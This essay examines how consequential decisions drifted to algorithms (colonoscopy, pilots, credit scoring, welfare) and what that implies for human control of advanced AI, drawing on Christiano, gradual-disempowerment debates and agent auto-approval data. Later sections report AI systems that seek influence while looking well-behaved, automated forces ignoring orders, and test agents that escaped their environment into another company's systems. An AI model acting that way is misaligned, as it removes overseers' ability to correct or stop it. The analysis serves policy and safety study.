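*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced software to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. From late 2021 the clinics used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients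 before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Given the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Lost skill is one explanation, but patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or the later period. The number of examinations at the clinics also nearly doubled from one period to the next, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was also below the old rate. Either the doctors had lost a good deal of skill and the software made up only part of it, or something about the patients or the workload had lowered both rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was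 the cause.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had such software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the software, and 36.3% after. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

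Removing the software altogether is a better test of reversal than alternating days. Still, the Norwegian figures do not rule out a drop of several points. The experienced doctors had also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The two studies suggest that a quick loss of skill is possible but far from certain.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Werfelman reports in *Use It or Lose It* (2015) that the pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

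That is discouraging for lending and welfare, where the work is almost entirely thinking. An organization can also lose a skill in a simpler way, when the people who have it leave. An underwriter who was 35 when Freddie Mac sent its letter in 1995 is now 66, old enough to have retired.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the underlying problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate routine work and leave people to take over when something unusual happens, which is when those people most need the skill they no longer practice. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447 in 2009. After an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, the automatic system handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Investigators listed the crew's lack of training in manual handling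 at high altitude among the contributing causes.

### Nothing left to compare with

Once software scores every case, no one records what a person would have decided without the score, as happened with RealPage's rents. Similarly, a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off never learns which of them would have repaid.

Even a comparison that seems sound can become misleading over time. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of the kind of software they studied compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, and that the doctors without it may already have changed through using it on other days. In their own clinics, the software appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before it arrived. A hospital manager who saw only the later figures would conclude that switching the software off would harm patients.

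Keeping a comparison group takes little work. The agency with a million cases could send a random 1% of them to reviewers who don't see the software's result. At 20 minutes each, those 10,000 cases would take two people about a year. If someone later checked which decisions had been wrong, the sample would be large enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point. Twitter kept a similar group for its feed.

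The sample means treating people differently at random, which is harder to defend for a welfare claim than for a list of tweets. An agency can avoid most of this by having the reviewers record their decisions without putting them into effect, and re-examining any case where they and the software disagree.

### Rules built around the software

Railways show how a standard can outlast the equipment it was designed for. Puffert traces the most common distance between rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. No equipment from those days is still running, but railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

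Credit scores have become hard to replace because lenders use them in setting prices, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in setting fees, and investors in estimating risk. Standard & Poor's contracts also required software developers to report any changes to their systems, which gave the developers another reason not to make them.

Governments' own budgets and rules can make a change just as hard to undo. Australia counted on Robodebt's savings in its budget, and it wrote the criteria for home-care funding into legal rules.

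Such arrangements also give some people a reason to want them to continue. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how, by the time a technology's risks are clear, groups with an interest in it have formed and obstruct controls. Stock exchanges that sell fast connections are an example.

Unlike a habit, a written rule has an author who can repeal it. But repealing the SEC's order protection rule would not remove the networks that firms built while it was in force.

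### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 its design would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to the air and to cities.

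Freddie Mac could easily have chosen a different number when it set the 660 credit score cutoff in 1995, but by the time the cutoff's effects were clear, no single company could withdraw it.

The dilemma does not explain or excuse the failures of Robodebt and Facebook's 2018 ranking change. In both cases, people inside the organization pointed out the problem while change was still easy, but someone with more authority preferred the savings or the metric.

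Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. A technology is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it costs little.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this ease of correction costs money. If nobody can predict what will go wrong, nobody can say how much of it to buy, and some mistakes will be too trivial to justify the expense. He proposes accepting that people can usually predict a little, and making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct. The objection is much stronger for a new invention than for the systems in these histories. After Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment software, an agency that automates debt notices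 has a good idea of what might go wrong and roughly what it would cost.

### Paying to keep a way back

*Who Can Change Course?*, a 2026 review of research on control over AI, lists the options an organization may want to keep after it starts using a system: modifying the system, moving to another supplier, returning to a simpler process, or ending the application while keeping the service going. The review also stresses that somebody must be able to turn a well-founded complaint into a change. An advisory panel cannot do this if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts.

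Public registers of algorithms help outsiders discover that a system exists. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but it held only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It is also hard to find a system that an agency withdrew because of a register entry. Amsterdam withdrew its system after its own trial, Sweden after journalists published an analysis, and Poland after a court ruling. A register might have helped the Swedish journalists start sooner, but it would not have given them the data they needed.

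Canada goes further with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an assessment that rates the system at one of four impact levels, based partly on how reversible its effects are. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan or backup in case the system becomes unavailable.

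Compliance has been the weak point. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University counted about 300 federal uses of AI, while the government had published only about 20 assessments. Many of the 300 did not make decisions about people or were older than the directive, so the true gap is smaller, but probably still large. "Reversible" in the directive refers to the effect on the person, so a fee that can be refunded counts as reversible even if the department can no longer work without the software that charged it.

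An expiry date forces somebody to decide again, but experience so far suggests that they usually decide to continue. For example, the price bands that limit sudden moves in US shares began in 2013 as a one-year pilot. The SEC kept extending the pilot until it made the bands permanent in 2019, which was probably the right decision.

For the 2024 Olympics, France permitted software that detects suspicious events in camera footage, with an end date of 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the permission, the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it did not belong in that bill, and the government put it in another bill. The end date still made supporters argue for the software in public twice. But an organization that has lost its staff and its basis for comparison by the end date has little choice but to renew. Expiry dates can also favor the software, as with RealPage,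 where the restrictions will expire but the program has no end date.

Aviation has the most experience keeping people in practice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US aviation regulator has repeatedly told airlines to maintain their pilots' manual skills, and according to Inside Science, some airlines encourage pilots to turn off the autopilot occasionally. Mortgage lenders have also kept underwriters, but mainly for the loans that software marks "caution". Underwriters who never see ordinary files have a poor sense of what a normal loan looks like.

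Knight Capital showed the danger of having no rehearsed shutdown. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. US exchanges must test their disaster plans with important members at least once a year, but those tests cover switching to backup computers. The closest thing to a test of whether the market needs its people came in March 2020, when the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of the pandemic and trading continued electronically for two months.

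A welfare agency could run the opposite test by switching off its software for a day and giving the cases to staff. With a million cases a year and 250 working days, about 4,000 cases would arrive that day. At 20 minutes per case, the agency would need 167 reviewers working eight hours each. If it had kept only the two reviewers for its 1% sample, they would finish 48 of the 4,000 cases.

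## What the record implies for human control of advanced AI

An agency that has kept two of the 167 reviewers it would need still has the legal right to decide every case itself. Many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on people having a similar right, and the five histories give reasons to doubt that it will be enough. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consequential decisions have moved to algorithms without an explicit decision to delegate.
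2. The pressures behind those moves (cost, speed, competition and defaults) also act on advanced AI.
3. Plans for human control often assume a recognizable moment at which people can refuse.
4. So nobody can take continued human control for granted.

The conclusion is modest. Someone who thinks people have a 95% chance of staying in control can accept it, as long as she thinks staying in control will take some effort.

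The histories support the claim about past decisions best in mortgage lending and share trading. Explicit decisions to delegate in other fields don't refute the claim, because it requires only some clear cases. It is harder to say whether, and how far, AI systems that can write, plan and act will follow the same pattern.

### Christiano's slow failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave an early account of how this could happen. He thought failure would more likely come in two parts than through the catastrophe people usually imagine, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise.

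The slow part begins because some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But nobody can use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to score the result. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, so Christiano expects them to crowd out goals that are hard to measure. For example, police could reduce reported crime without preventing any. An agency can cut the calls it gets by leaving its phone number off its letters, as Australia's benefits department did, without helping anyone who would have called.

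For a while, people can notice that a measure has gone wrong and fix it, as Facebook did when it cut the points for an angry emoji. Christiano worries that the system will become too complex for people to fix, and that they will hand the repairs to machines that also pursue something measurable. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether things were worse. He writes that "there may not be any discrete point" at which everyone recognizes the failure. A country that slowed down alone would fall behind economically and militarily.

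The sudden part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, so such a system would have a strong reason to perform well, and developers could produce one without being able to tell it from the kind they intended to build. These systems would stay useful until a war or cyberattack caused many of them to fail together, when people could no longer manage without them. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

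The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that this wording hid how violent the end would be, since AI systems would control the armies by then. Christiano agreed that he had understated the violence. Shulman also doubted that the slow stage would last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that does what they intend, he argued that they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to undo such things, they would soon lose nearly everything else. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the slow failure is likely enough to worry about, though it treats none of its three objections as decisive. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

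On the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might eventually be unable to reverse such a change. By then the automated system would be much more powerful than they were and could stop them. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them machines, would also oppose going back. None of the earlier algorithms could resist in this way. The opposition to changing them came from people and companies, such as stock exchanges that sold fast connections.

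### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. One reason is that people can steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions have needed people's work and cooperation, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. The importance of this dependence is hard to see because it has existed in every society so far.

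In their example, farmers, truck drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they work too. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

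Governments have depended on people in a similar way. They needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. States funded mainly by oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

Suppose two governments each raise $100 billion a year in taxes. One gets $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from AI companies, and the other gets the reverse. If a protest movement persuades a quarter of workers to stop paying taxes, the first government loses $20 billion and the second loses $5 billion. Citizens of both countries may have the same right to vote, but those in the first can put more financial pressure on their government.

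Culture is the third system in the argument. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, because only living people could spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the three systems to weaken each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks. In the worst one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. All of this can happen without AI systems plotting together, as long as companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or faster option and competitors overtake those that refuse.

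Airlines felt the same competitive pressure when they adopted pricing software. But Kulveit and colleagues treat trading and recommendation algorithms as a small exception in an economy that people still mostly run. The five histories can therefore illustrate the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they are not steps toward the outcome those researchers fear.

Robodebt is slight evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Unemployed Australians had very little economic power over their government, yet tribunals, journalists and the Federal Court helped to end the scheme. Formal rights can evidently protect people whose work the state does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the judges, lawyers and reporters were all people, and that the scheme might have continued if the state had automated their jobs too.

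*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because a society in serious trouble might not be able to keep building data centers.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and improving democratic institutions. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

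### Who would lose power?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson raises the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power, and he doesn't see how everyone would lose power otherwise. Wages might disappear, but people who own shares and land would still receive income, and AI could invest it for them. With truthful AI advisers, the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment by aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

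Kulveit replied in the comments that this depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks disempowerment could still happen if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts tolerably well. A government's AI would serve the government as an institution, and the person leading it might have little say. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name even though the king cannot decide how to spend it.

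Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed for defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The tax authority therefore shows how a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is a poor example of power being lost unnoticed. The mortgage underwriter suits Kulveit's purpose better. Freddie Mac told underwriters that they were still responsible for judging each file, but over the following decade software took over most of the judging without open conflict.

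The discussion of property was less conclusive. According to a reply on Kulveit's behalf, a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone with no valuable skills who loses them may starve, so property rights would matter far more than they do now. The reply also mentioned barriers to investing in the best companies. Davidson's side answered that these barriers would hold back AI systems at least as much as people, and would make some people much richer than others, as Davidson predicts.

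Davidson also asks why people could not deal with a gradual problem as it appears, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That hope is reasonable, but Facebook's ranking change and Robodebt count against it. In both cases, staff noticed the problem early and their superiors carried on.

In the same post, Davidson tries to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies selling to customers who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. The companies gradually stop offering the more truthful assistants, partly because those make the companies look bad, and eventually nobody has an assistant that will warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks the companies' employees would want truthful AI and that leaders would have strong reasons to coordinate.

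Another of the paper's authors doubted that leaders would coordinate even with good advice. Someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI act unchecked afterwards, and each person who took such a deal would pressure rivals to do the same.

Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about who loses influence. In pricing and welfare, power moved mostly to the organizations that owned the software, which fits the objection that the owners hold the power. But his version is only a little more reassuring, because almost everyone would lose influence if a few hundred people ended up with it.

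Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI may be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse control to an aligned AI that would do better. His view has support in one narrow area, from the bail judges who did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. But he assumes that people can tell whether an AI is aligned, and they can't learn that from its good results on easy cases.

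In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but says he is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. He writes that any single person would be helpless if the rest of society united against her, but that this rarely happens except to criminals, because other people don't collude that well. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humanity either. He expects many competing, widely owned systems, with "checks and balances forever".

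Cowen's point about collusion is strong against stories in which AI systems conspire, but weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who say their argument does not require coordination. German gas stations, for example, saw their margins rise when both local competitors used pricing software, although there was no sign of an agreement between them. Competition can also cause this kind of problem, as when each stock trader buys a faster connection because the others have one. Cowen's question about whether humans were ever in control is harder to answer. No person or committee was steering the mortgage market in 1990, but a borrower could argue with an underwriter. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of influence, spread across millions of small dealings, to disappear.

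### Narrow tools and general ones

The comparison with earlier algorithms may understate the danger. A credit score could only rank borrowers, but an advanced AI might be able to lobby Congress against its removal or regain access to a bank's systems after the bank stopped using it. It would also be harder to replace if a company used it for accounts, hiring and legal advice, because the company would have to find a substitute for all three at once.

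AI agents have already got around limits that their developers set. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Agents eventually got out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Knight Capital's runaway trading program, by contrast, did enormous damage only by repeating a few instructions that people had written.

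But advanced AI gets far more attention than credit scoring ever did. Freddie Mac's 1995 letter interested the trade press. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published detailed arguments for regulating their own industry, and the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models.

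Attention does not remove the pressure to compete. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly felt they could not safely slow down alone, and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. A landlord who feared being the only one without YieldStar faced similar pressure, but had much less at stake and did not want a regulator to intervene.

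General AI could also reduce the staff time needed for human oversight. Australian officials said they lacked the staff to find out when people had earned their money. An AI system could write to every employer, read the payslips and give an official a one-page summary with the doubtful points marked. The official might then have enough time and information, which are two of the conditions for effective review. But Christiano argued that if the systems under review can outthink people, the reviewers' tools must be automated too, and those tools may develop the same faults.

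### Letting the agent carry on

The best current evidence on delegation comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's behalf. By default, it originally needed the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, which is level 5 on the automation scale. Users could also choose to approve everything automatically.

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how often users auto-approve an agent's actions. Blockchain News reports that new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier, suggests that the increase in auto-approval reflects "a steady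 accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just be changing a default that never suited them.

The rise in interruptions is encouraging because it suggests that some people who stop approving each step still watch and intervene when something looks wrong. But people who reach 750 sessions are probably keener on the tool than those who gave up after ten, so some of the difference may have existed from the start. Users may also interrupt just to add an instruction, rather than because they caught a mistake.

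According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes AI research, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it.

Anthropic later changed the default on several Claude Code subscription plans, so that the agent works without asking the user to approve each step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of requests, and that the new mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Business customers who adopted it also submitted about 25% more batches of code changes. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers describe "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop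 paying attention.

This closely resembles the invented case of the bank whose software supplier changed a setting so that loans went out unless somebody objected. The main difference is that Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and explained how to choose another default. Anthropic made an explicit decision about its product, but an employer whose programmers kept working after the update may never have decided whether an agent should change its code without approval.

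Anthropic's reasoning is also hard to dismiss. If people approve 97% of requests without looking, removing the requests loses very little. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that nobody was looking, any more than Polish clerks' low override rate did, and a company that sells AI gains when its agents run for longer. But Anthropic's tests are a kind of evidence that most of the organizations in the five histories never collected. The order of events is still worrying, because people get too many requests to consider properly, their review becomes nominal, and that becomes a good reason to abolish it.

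How much control programmers have given up depends on what one counts. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind's models also write most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A person can direct work that she no longer types, just as a bank manager can set a cut-off score without reading applications. The DeepMind figure doesn't show how much steering people did, since one sentence of instructions and a day of close supervision might both count.

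Conversations with chatbots raise a different problem, because the user may hand over her own judgment. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against them. In some, the chatbot wrote a whole message to a partner and the user seemed to send it unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 of them daily.

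Such cases became more common over the period studied, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings alone would therefore train it toward such conversations, which is the kind of failure Christiano described. The researchers measured the potential for harm from the text of conversations, so they could not tell how many people were worse off.

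### Waiting for the moment to refuse

Many safety plans concentrate on the release of a new model, when a company or government tests it and somebody decides whether the public may have it. Release gives people a clear chance to refuse, but Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues against making it the main safety checkpoint. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so they will be under pressure to rush anything that must happen first. A model can also do harm inside the company before release. She would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter.

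Neither approach would have caught the change at a company whose programmers gradually stopped approving their agents' actions. Each programmer chooses to switch on automatic approval at a definite moment, but at a company with 5,000 programmers those choices are spread over a year or two, and there is no single day on which the company itself hands over its code. Fortunato similarly argues that the EU's AI Act evaluates individual models, much as regulators examined individual banks before the financial crisis and missed the danger in the system as a whole.

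An important group of plans relies on a single recognizable moment, but others do not. The AI Act also requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system at any time while it is running. This avoids the problem of choosing the right day, but oversight may again become nominal, since a person who can intervene on any day can easily put it off every day. Such plans need the measures that keep a decision reversible, such as trained staff and a rehearsed shutdown.

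### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever cede decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. People who hold this view often compare it to self-driving cars, saying that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

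Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told an interviewer in February that he favored handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

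Other executives had spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a New York Times conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposed letting AI govern, but thought that letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases.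 He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

Amodei said his rivals were repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

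Amodei's February remark and his denial are compatible if by "life-critical cases" he meant tasks such as driving. His distinction between performing a task and governing is sensible, but it would have been of little help in the five histories. Freddie Mac's software performed the task of assessing mortgage applications, and in doing so it helped determine who could buy a home. Australia's benefits department automated the task of calculating debts. A rule against letting AI govern would have allowed both, unless somebody had recognized at the time how much governing each task involved.

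The companies' disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, since all of them sell products that do more and more work without supervision. But they are at least discussing delegation publicly and in advance, whereas American borrowers had no such debate before credit scores spread.

In a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, who is in charge of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged his audience to reject the consensus and published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own.

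Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who fits Ball's description. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently and said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Someone who believes this could help give an AI permanent control of humanity without feeling that he had decided anything.
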